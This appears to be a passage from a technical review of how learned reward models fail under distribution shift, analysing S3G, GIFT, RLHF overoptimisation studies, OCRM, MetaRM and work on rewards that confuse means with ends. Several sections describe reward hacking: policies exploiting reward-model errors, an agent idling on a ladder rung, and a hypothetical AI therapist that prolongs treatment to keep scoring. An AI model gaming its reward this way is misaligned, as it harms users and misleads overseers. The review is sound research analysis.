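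Finn and colleagues write that in their experiments reward regression is "often more effective" than reusing the ordinary policy, but in their table it is better only for the half-cheetah. Much of the difficulty in the obstacle task must lie in learning to get around a tall obstacle, because even the oracle, whose reward had no error, scored only 36%, compared with 29% with a learned reward.

Finn and colleagues offer a similar explanation for S3G's lead over the oracle. When practice is limited, another reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. Suppose the reward is closeness to a goal on the far side of an obstacle. A robot pressed up against the obstacle is already close, and it has to give up some reward to go around. A reward function inferred from successful detours can reward each step of the detour, which designers call shaping. In S3G the inferred reward also changes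 as the policy improves, which provides a sort of curriculum.

The comparison was uneven, though, because in the obstacle task the oracle trained on 250 samples, while S3G had 250 from the labelled environment and another 300 from the unlabelled one. In the half-cheetah task, Finn and colleagues started the oracle from the ordinary policy, and it outperformed S3G. Extra practice cannot fully explain S3G's advantage in the obstacle task, because reward regression had as much practice there and did far worse. A mixture of shaping and practice seems likely, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

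A success rate measures the policy, and a policy can fail even when its reward is accurate. S3G can therefore beat the oracle even though its learned reward cannot be closer to the target than the true one. *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports that, in an unfamiliar scene, a hand-written reward gave sensible scores to a successful run, but a policy trained with that kind of reward sometimes failed to lower its gripper or place the object.

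### If the owner wanted something else

Suppose the half-cheetah's owner rewards it for hopping over garden borders 0.2 metres high. The owner also wants it to stay on the near side of the half-metre wall between the garden and the neighbour's, but never gives it rewards at the wall. The robot observes its joint angles, position and velocities, but not the height of the obstacle. The reward network therefore receives the same input when the robot lands just beyond a border as when it lands just beyond the wall. This is concept shift, because the correct reward for that input is high at the border and low at the wall.

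S3G would train the robot to jump into the neighbour's garden. All its demonstrations come from the low borders, where jumping was right. The runs at the high wall record only what the robot did, not what the owner thought of it. As with the two owners of the vacuum robot, S3G could not distinguish this owner from one who wanted the robot to jump over the wall.

More practice would make the problem worse. The ordinary policy would often fail to clear the high wall and so stay in the right garden by accident, but S3G is designed to remove such failures. Meanwhile, the training records would look good, because the robot's runs would resemble the demonstrations more and more closely.

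### One change in a scene, two users

S3G's designer decides in advance that the reward is the same everywhere. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) ask the user instead. In their example, a robot that learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when a customer asks it for a glass one.

Suppose the factory wanted the robot to fetch mugs of any material. One customer agrees, so the glass mug is a new input under the old target, which makes this covariate shift. A second customer thinks of the glass object as a cup and does not want it when asking for a mug. For this customer the same object deserves a different reward, which makes it concept shift. The camera image is identical in both homes. (Peng and colleagues call a change in the user's reward a "reward shift". Unlike Tang, Chen and He, they do mean that the target has changed.)

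In a pilot study, none of the five people asked why the robot failed identified the relevant features better than chance. Peng and colleagues therefore show users an edited scene in which the robot would have acted correctly. The user first watches the robot fail and demonstrates once what it should have done. A program then changes as few features of the scene as it can to make the robot's existing policy act as the user did. For example, if the robot would have fetched a ceramic mug from the same spot, the material probably caused the failure.

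The user now says whether material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration with every other material it can draw and trains the policy on all of them. If it should, the program trains the policy on the original demonstration alone.

Twenty people took part in the main study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each judged 12 failures in three simulated settings: a simple navigation task, a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, and a robot arm at a table. In all three, people identified the changed feature significantly more accurately after seeing the edited scene. Everyone first judged each failure without the edited scene, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look.

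The researchers also varied whether the changed feature mattered to the goal, as it did for "go to the blue object" but not for "go to any goal". When it mattered, participants correctly rejected the edited scene (one with a red object, for instance) 79% of the time. Peng and colleagues take this as confirmation that people have preferences that a task description leaves out. That seems too strong, because the researchers had assigned the goals. The result shows that people can usually apply an assigned goal to a new scene.

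If a user says that colour is irrelevant when it matters, the program copies the demonstration in every colour and trains the robot on the mistake. Peng and colleagues measured the benefit of retraining only for covariate shifts, the changes that were irrelevant to the goal. For concept shift, they tested whether people could recognise it, but not how well the robot then learned the new target.

Even so, the user's answer gives this method information about the target in the new conditions, which S3G never receives. One answer about the glass mug is enough to distinguish the two customers. But the method can ask only about features that the designer listed beforehand, and it needs software that can edit those features realistically. It also treats each feature as either irrelevant or fixed at one value, so a user who would accept blue or green but not red cannot say so.

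### Reward models for many robots

These experiments are dated in one respect, since they used separate networks for narrow tasks. S3G's networks for the tasks without a camera had two hidden layers of 40 units each. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) also aimed to use as few human reward annotations as possible, but for robots that learn from logged data. According to *RoboReward* (2026), work on learned robot rewards has typically focused on one reward model for one robot setup.

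Recent projects try to cover many settings. *Large Reward Models* (2026) draws on videos from 24 sources. To label progress, it samples 11 frames at even intervals from the start to the end of each recording and counts later frames as greater progress. *Robometer* (2026) adds comparisons between whole runs, which lets it learn from failed attempts that have no reward labels.

Broad training data should reduce model error because fewer scenes are then entirely new. In *RoboScape-R*, a learned reward with no training on a new scene gave a successful run there scores that the paper calls "meaningless", while a reward from a model with far more training data still worked. But the labels on broad data still depend on a particular goal. A frame three quarters of the way through a video counts as 75% progress because whoever made the recording wanted that ending. Someone who wants a different ending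 needs different labels for the same frames.

### GIFT

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to extend a reward to objects absent from training. In its example, a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a scrubber on the table. Reweighting cannot help because there are no labels for clay. Matching objects by appearance pairs the paintbrush with the scrubber, and matching by name pairs it with the toothbrush.

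GIFT first gives the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) the person's demonstrations alongside runs from a default controller, and asks what the person was trying to achieve. The answer might be "pack art supplies". The language model then names the property that the relevant objects share, and finally matches each new object to one from training or marks it as a distractor. Clay becomes "paintbrush" and the toothbrush becomes "distractor". The old reward function, $R_\theta$, scores the run with these substitutions:

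$$\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big)$$

Here $\xi'$ is the new run, $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intent and $f_{\hat\omega}$ makes the substitutions. GIFT learns $R_\theta$ from the demonstrations using the same exponential model of behaviour as S3G, and then keeps $R_\theta$ fixed.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. They gave each method pairs of runs and checked how often its reward ranked the preferred run higher. A known reward function, not users, determined which run was preferred. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% when the arm had to carry a mug or sweep up around a spill, and by 20% when it had to pack a backpack or fill a drawer. The methods it beat included the same language model without the inferred intent.

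Two of the tasks also used a physical Franka robot arm. Each method scored four possible runs, each with a different unfamiliar object, and GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone among the valuables. These results show how the methods ranked the runs, not how often the arm would complete the job.

GIFT allows the objects to change but assumes that the intent stays the same. The right match depends on that intent. Clay is equivalent to a paintbrush when the intent is "pack art supplies", but it is a distractor when the intent is "set aside painting supplies". If the person who taught the robot to pack for an art class is now packing for the library, GIFT will still choose the clay. The experiments included packing reading material, but as a separate intent for the language model to infer from demonstrations.

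Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the substitutions can distort the reward:

$$\big|\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R_\theta(\xi')\big| \;\leq\; L \sum_t (1 - K_t)$$

$K_t$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the state at step $t$ and its substitute, and $L$ limits how much the reward can differ between dissimilar states. The bound compares the score after substitution with the score that the old reward function would have given the clay directly. But that direct score may be arbitrary, which is why GIFT exists, and neither score is the person's target. In the experiments, $K_t$ is always 0 or 1. When it is 1, the bound assumes that the old reward function already scores clay and paintbrush identically, which would make the substitution unnecessary.

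GIFT cannot yet abstain when the intent is unclear, and Amin and colleagues suggest that future versions ask the user. This would help with ambiguous demonstrations. But the art-class demonstrations might be clear, and then a robot that asks only when it is unsure of the intent behind them would not ask on the day of the library trip.

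## Language models that move away from the answers people labelled

RLHF training itself gives the reward model new inputs by changing what the language model writes, whereas a household robot gets new inputs when somebody puts it in a different home.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a policy trains against the reward model without drifting too far from where it began. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. This starting policy, $\pi^1$, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, $\hat R$, to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then writes new answers, which nobody labels. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO)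 makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

To limit the drift, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\hat R(s,a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^1(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current policy from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) takes this known form as its starting point.

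Suppose 1% of the starting policy's summaries end in a question, and the reward model scores these summaries 0.2 too high. This error hardly matters for the labelled answers. But with $\beta$ at 0.05, it multiplies the odds of such summaries by $e^4$, or about 55, so they make up 36% of the new policy's summaries.

### Overoptimisation

Training against a reward model for too long makes the answers worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Measuring it takes many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies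 against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

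where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or something else is involved. Covariate shift is a plausible explanation, since a proxy may make larger errors on answers unlike the ones it was trained on.

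A KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

More labels allow the policy to move further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%. Raising $K$ far beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

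Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model directly in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They inserted, deleted and replaced random words in posts and their summaries, then checked how often the model still picked the summary people had preferred. Its accuracy fell more when they damaged the summaries than when they damaged the posts. With slightly damaged summaries, the model was overconfident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With badly damaged ones, its confidence fell far enough to match its accuracy better than it had on the original summaries.

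Pikus and colleagues acknowledge that random words are a crude substitute for what a policy does in training. They also don't describe relabelling the summaries, and a person might no longer prefer the same summary once about half the words in each are random. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from outdated labels.

Pikus and colleagues also propose a warning signal for unfamiliar answers, which treats a pair as more familiar the higher its scores are. It detected the damaged summaries better than the damaged posts. The signal looks less suitable for RLHF, where the policy learns to write whatever gets a high score, because an answer that scores highly by exploiting an error in the reward model would look especially familiar.

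### Why unlimited labels are not enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimisation as "covariate shift under model misspecification". Shimodaira found that weights help in this case. With unlimited labels, ordinary fitting finds the reward model that best predicts preferences between answers from $\pi^1$, the policy whose answers people labelled. Once training has changed the policy to $\pi^i$, developers need the reward model that best predicts preferences between that policy's answers. These two reward models will generally differ if none in the family is exactly right.

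The table avoided the problem for the vacuum robot, but a larger network can't always do the same, because some patterns of preference don't come from any set of rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population that prefers answer 2 to answer 1, answer 3 to answer 2, and answer 1 to answer 3, each time by two to one. Bradley-Terry rewards cannot reproduce this cycle, however large the network is.

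The best-fitting rewards then depend on how often the policy writes each answer, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the policy rarely writes answer 3, most of the informative comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, and the fit ranks answer 2 above answer 1. If the policy nearly always writes answer 3, people mostly compare answers 1 and 2 with answer 3. They usually prefer answer 1 to answer 3 and answer 3 to answer 2, so the fit ranks answer 1 above answer 2.

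Munos and colleagues suggest replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and directly predicts which one a person would prefer. The ideal preference model essentially does not depend on which policy generated the answers, but a model trained on limited labels can still be wrong about answers unlike any in the data.

### The weight, and what cancels

Ackermann and colleagues keep the reward model and reweight its labels. Each labelled example consists of a prompt $s$, the winning answer $a_w$ and the losing answer $a_l$. Its probability has four factors: the probability of the prompt, the probability that the policy writes each answer, and the probability that a person prefers $a_w$ to $a_l$. The weight is the ratio of this product under the current policy to the same product under the starting one:

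$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)} = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original policy to write one answer in a pair and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

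The preference probability, $P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)$, cancels because the covariate-shift assumption makes it the same in the numerator and denominator of the weight. Under this assumption, people choose between the same two answers in the same way in both conditions. If their preferences had changed, the weight would also need the ratio of the new preference probability to the old one, which cannot be estimated from the old labels. $P(s)$ cancels too, because the method assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same.

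A language model provides the probability of any answer, so developers can calculate the ratio exactly instead of estimating it. However, they need access to the policy that generated the labelled answers. Ackermann and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, since some preference data comes from other sources.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound, which holds with high probability, on how far the weighted reward model's prediction loss on the new policy's answers can exceed the lowest loss possible in its family. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, $W$, and shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. One of its two terms is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so if $W$ doubles, keeping that term the same takes four times as many labels. The bound concerns predictions of preferences, and Ackermann and colleagues note that it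 does not guarantee the best policy.

### Training in stages

The weights go out of date whenever the policy changes. Refitting the reward model after every update would take far too long, so off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM) refits it only between stages of training. The first stage is ordinary RLHF with an unweighted reward model. After 100,000 training samples, OCRM calculates the weights for the current policy, refits the reward model to the original labels with those weights, and continues training the policy against the new scores.

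At the start of each new stage, OCRM also resets PPO's value network, which estimates expected reward, because its estimates were based on the old reward model. The KL penalty is then measured from the latest policy instead of the starting one, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried OCRM on a toy problem where the policy chose a point in a square and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and ordinary PPO stalled. With two refits, OCRM came close to the best possible policy.

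They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to answer short requests (Alpaca-Farm). An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference answer. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

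| Task | Language model | Starting policy | DPO | Ordinary RL | OCRM, 2 stages | OCRM, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short requests | Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
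| Short requests | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

On summarization, three stages of OCRM beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 percentage points. On Alpaca-Farm the gain was only 3 or 4 points, and for Pythia the third stage made the result slightly worse. Only the first row averages several runs with different random seeds. The others come from one run each, so the small differences on Alpaca-Farm could be due to chance.

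The comparison was otherwise fairly even. For summaries, PPO and three-stage OCRM each trained on 300,000 samples, but OCRM took about 19% longer because of the refits. A different penalty strength would have improved PPO, but Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned the penalty strength for OCRM either.

### How much weighting is left

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or pieces of words), so raw weights vary enormously and a few labels would dominate the fit. For example, if each of 50 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the answer becomes 117 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of almost 14,000.

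In the toy problem, Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights. For the language models they flattened them. If $r$ is the raw weight, the flattened weight is

$$\left(\frac{r}{0.9 + 0.1\,r}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction is always below 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, so no label can have a weight above 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, but only slowly. A pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986, and one that has become $10^{43}$ times less likely has a weight of 0.906.

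For the vacuum robot, full weighting changed the slope of the line from 1.05 to −0.05, while the flattened weights would change it only from 1.053 to 1.052. The effective sample size is another measure of how little weighting remains. If half the labels had a weight of 1 and the other half 0.9, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the number of labels.

Ackermann and colleagues say that an exponent of 0.001 approximately takes the geometric mean of the ratios for single tokens. But for their Alpaca-Farm answers of 106 tokens, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009, or 0.005 for a pair of answers. Their smaller exponent flattens the ratios much more than a geometric mean would.

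The weights may still have some effect, since a neural network can respond to small, systematic changes in emphasis. But the bound and the argument about unlimited labels apply to the raw weights. After this much flattening, the refitted reward model is very close to one fitted with equal weights, so a gain of 10 points needs another explanation or much stronger evidence.

### Separating the weights from everything else

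Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the other changes on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value network raised this to 60.0%. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

Moving the reference point therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This should have been risky by the paper's reasoning, because it let the policy move away from the only answers on which the original reward model was known to be accurate. The reward model must have remained useful further from those answers than the theory suggests. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

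The remaining 4.2 points combine the effect of refitting the reward model with the effect of the weights. None of the runs refits it with equal weights, which would have separated the two. Refitting alone could help, because a second network fitted to the same labels may make different mistakes, and the policy would stop benefiting from the first network's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues cite several groups that obtained better policies by training with more than one reward model. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since results for PPO and OCRM in the main experiment had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points across random seeds.

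A comparison of exponents is also inconclusive. With two stages and no mixture in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Increasing the exponent thirtyfold had no consistent effect. The comparison did not include an exponent of zero, which would give every label the same weight.

The language-model results are good evidence that training in stages works, but they only weakly support reweighting as the reason. The toy problem supports reweighting more directly, because Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights there and measured the reward model's accuracy as well as the policy's reward.

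### Overlap on paper

Reweighting also needs overlap, which means that the starting policy could in principle have written any answer the current policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always satisfy this condition, because their last step, a softmax, gives every possible answer a probability above zero.

In practice, the starting policy might never write the answers that the current policy typically gives. The paper's plots for the summarisation task extend beyond a KL divergence of 40. At that distance, a typical answer from the current policy is $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The starting policy would need to write at least that many answers to the prompt, on average, to produce an exact copy. The dataset contained 278,496 pairs across all prompts.

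The labelled data does not need to contain exact copies of the current policy's answers, because a reward model can generalise from similar ones. A summary that mentions the dog and the chocolate is probably better than one that leaves out the dog, whatever the wording. The score for a new answer then depends on how the network generalises. Reweighting the labelled answers only changes how much each one counts in training, so it cannot help if the current policy has developed a pattern that appears in none of them.

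### A judge who never changes

The gold model's preferences are fixed, and it both labels the training pairs and judges the final policy. The preference probabilities are therefore the same in training and evaluation, so concept shift cannot occur. This is also true of the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, and the win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three stages of OCRM. GPT-4.1 nano also provided both the labels and the judgments, so this test ruled out concept shift too.

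If a judge with different tastes took over after the labelling, OCRM would calculate the same weights, because they depend only on the two policies. The gold model always prefers the answer it scores higher, so the old label's correct weight would be zero for any pair on which the two judges firmly disagree. The new judge would give the opposite label, which never occurs in the data, and the robot's noise-free daytime scores had the same gap.

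### The chi-squared coverage bound

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong a reward model can be about a policy's average reward. Let $J_{\hat r}$ be the average reward that the reward model predicts for the current policy's answers, and $J_{r^*}$ the average under the true target. Then

$$\big|J_{\hat r} - J_{r^*}\big| \;\leq\; C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2} = \sqrt{E_{\text{old}}\big[w^2\big]}$$

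$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that produced its training data. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, also measures how much the new distribution differs from the old, but very large weights affect it more than they affect the KL divergence. The square of the coverage coefficient, $C$, is the number of labels divided by the effective sample size. The robot's effective sample size was 40% of the number of labels, so its $C$ is about 1.58.

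The robot's unweighted line had a squared error of 0.43 in the old flat. By the bound, its prediction of the average reward in the dirtier flat could be wrong by at most about 1.03, and the actual error was 0.39. At night the formula still gives 1.03, because the frequencies are the same, but the error was 4.4. The bound fails there because it assumes a fixed target.

Tang and colleagues also assume overlap and a finite $\chi^2$, and $L$ must be the error relative to the true target, which they say usually can't be observed directly from pairwise labels. Developers can measure how often the reward model predicts people's choices, but that is a different quantity.

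For language models, $C$ can become very large, because it is at least $e^{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. At a divergence of 10, which best-of-n sampling reaches with 60,000 answers, $C$ is at least 148. Tang and colleagues scale rewards from 0 to 1, so the bound then gives no information unless the typical error on labelled answers is below 0.7% of that range. At a divergence of 40, $C$ is at least 480 million, so the bound is useful only while the policy stays close to the labelled answers.

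Tang and colleagues also bound $C$ by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. The prompt factor is large when users ask things that the labelled prompts hardly covered, and the answer factor is large when training has changed the policy's answers too much. In either case, labelling data closer to what the policy now handles would make $C$ smaller.

Using a reward model to choose the weights can add another error. Higuchi and colleagues study a simplified problem in which the ideal weights depend on the true reward, because the best policy does. Nobody knows the true reward, so a practical method must use an approximate one. They prove that an imperfect approximation amplifies the error from limited data and from the network's limited flexibility. This matters most when $\beta$ is small, which concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

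### Using new answers without labels

OCRM reweights the old answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, train the reward model on new, unlabelled answers from the current policy as well as the old ones. They observe that a reward model gradually loses the ability to tell such new answers apart. Their method, MetaRM, spreads out the scores of the new answers while preserving the preferences in the original pairs.

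*MetaRM* (2024) sets out mathematically how the two aims interact. The method first takes a trial step that increases the differences between the reward model's scores for new answers. It then calculates how the adjusted model should change to predict the old preferences better, and applies that change to the original model. This gives more influence to old pairs from which the model learns distinctions that also separate the new answers. MetaRM therefore resembles reweighting, but it selects labels by their effect on the network, whereas OCRM uses the probabilities of the answers.

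On a dataset about harmless answers, human judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one 48% of the time after one round and 63% after two. The share of comparisons the trained policy lost fell from 20% to 9%. Unlike a gold model, these judges could in principle disagree with the original labels. But the starting policy had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from MetaRM.

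MetaRM pushes the scores of new answers apart, but the reward model still learns which answer should score higher from the old pairs, so MetaRM relies on the old preferences as much as OCRM does. For example, the original labellers may have preferred detailed answers, while the people who now use the chatbot want short ones. MetaRM would help the reward model distinguish new answers that differ slightly in detail, and the reward model would then favour the longer answer more reliably.

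Another approach invents labels for the new answers. Reward Learning on Policy, which Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, has the current policy write several answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. It then labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. On summaries it did worse than ordinary PPO, scoring 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% with Pythia 1B and 72.8% against 80.5% with Qwen. The invented labels favour whatever the policy writes most often, including any bad habit it has already learned in training.

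## Labels that record means instead of ends

People often prefer one situation to another because of what it will lead to. Such a preference depends on how the world works as well as on what they want, so the right label can change even when their final aims stay the same.

Suppose a robot is outside a room with one step left before its task ends. Its owner values getting it into the room at 3 and the nuisance of it carrying a key at −1. If the door is locked, a robot with the key can go in, for a total of 2, while a robot without it stays outside and gets 0. If the door is open, the totals are 2 with the key and 3 without. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance that the owner would rather see the robot holding the key:

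| Door | Worth of having the key | Worth of lacking it | Chance of preferring the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Open | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

Suppose the owner gives all the labels in a house with a locked door, and the reward model's only input is whether the robot has the key. The model learns to score having the key 2 points higher than not having it. In a house with an open door, the owner would score having the key 1 point lower than not having it. As with the vacuum robot at night, reweighting the old labels cannot correct this.

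### Reward and value

Reward is how good a state is in itself. Value is the total reward expected from that state onwards, so it also depends on the dynamics (how actions change the state) and on the policy that will choose the actions. The key has a reward of −1 in both houses, but having it raises the value by 2 when the door is locked and lowers it by 1 when the door is open.

Philosophers call what people want for its own sake a terminal goal, and what they want as a means to something else an instrumental goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

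Whether the key example counts as concept shift depends on how the designer defines the target. If the target is the owner's preference between having the key and lacking it, the target has changed. If it is the owner's reward for each state, the target is the same in both houses and the reward model was wrong from the start, because it treated the key as an end. Nobody would have noticed the error while the door was locked, since fetching the key was the right thing to do. Either way, the old preference labels no longer describe what the owner would choose.

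The designer could add the door to the inputs, which would turn the concept shift into a lack of overlap, as with the vacuum robot's clock. But many changes in dynamics, such as a worn gear or a slippery floor, aren't visible in any single state.

### How a reward model learns value

Marklund and colleagues use a model of choice that takes the future into account. People compare two short recordings of behaviour. For a recording that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the model assumes that people judge

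$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

which is called the bootstrapped return. The sum is the reward along the way, and $V(s_T)$ is the value of the state where the recording stops. Choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with bootstrapped returns in place of rewards. Standard reward learning makes the same assumption without $V$, as if people ignored everything after the recording ends.

Their theorem shows that standard reward learning from such choices produces a fitted reward, $\hat r$, equal to the value function plus a constant. The theorem assumes that each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that chains of comparisons connect all the states.

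The proof compares two recordings that both begin in $s_0$, so the reward of $s_0$ cancels. People choose the recording that ends in $s$ over the one that ends in $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $V(s) - V(s')$. The standard method attributes the same probability to $\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$. The logistic function gives a different probability for every difference, so the two differences must be equal. Following the chain of comparisons extends this equality to every pair of states. In the locked house, $\hat r$ would be 2 higher with the key than without it.

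With longer recordings, more of the rewards along the way enter the comparison, and the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

### A slight mixture and the worst policy

Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which a reward model that rewards useful steps does the worst possible damage, even though one might expect such a model to do little harm and perhaps even speed up learning.

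The policy starts in a common state with a reward of 0. If it chooses to move, it reaches a middle state with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The middle state has a reward of −1, and from there the policy can stay or move to the goal, which has a reward of $M$. The goal leads straight back to the common state.

In one illustration, Marklund and colleagues set $M$ to 20 and $\epsilon$ to 1/15. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average: 15 in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best average available. The formulas that Marklund and colleagues derive for the value function give these figures, with the common state's value set to zero:

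| State | Reward | Value | 87% reward, 13% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.86 |

If the reward model has learned value, staying in the middle state scores 16.8 at every step, while a full cycle averages 2.1 per step. The policy therefore stays in the middle state forever. Its true average reward is −1, which is the lowest possible in this environment and worse than if it had never left the common state.

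A mixture that is only 13% value gives the same result, because staying scores 1.31 per step and the cycle scores 1.24. With a goal worth 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the common state at each step, a value share of just over 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for the mixture earns −1, however small the share of value, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

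In the example, the policy can't collect a high reward often, but it can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. Marklund and colleagues find the same combination in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player had to use a ladder to get a key, and finishing the level ended the game. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the trained program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from therapists' transcripts. It might keep persuading patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, because each success scores well and a cured patient would stop coming.

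Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight mixtures of reward and value applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work. They caution that outside this example, learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of the two.

### From one environment to another

These theorems all concern a single environment, where the dynamics are the same when people give labels and when the policy acts. They show that a reward model can be wrong even in the conditions where people gave the labels. They don't show what happens when the dynamics change, so applying them to concept shift takes a further inference.

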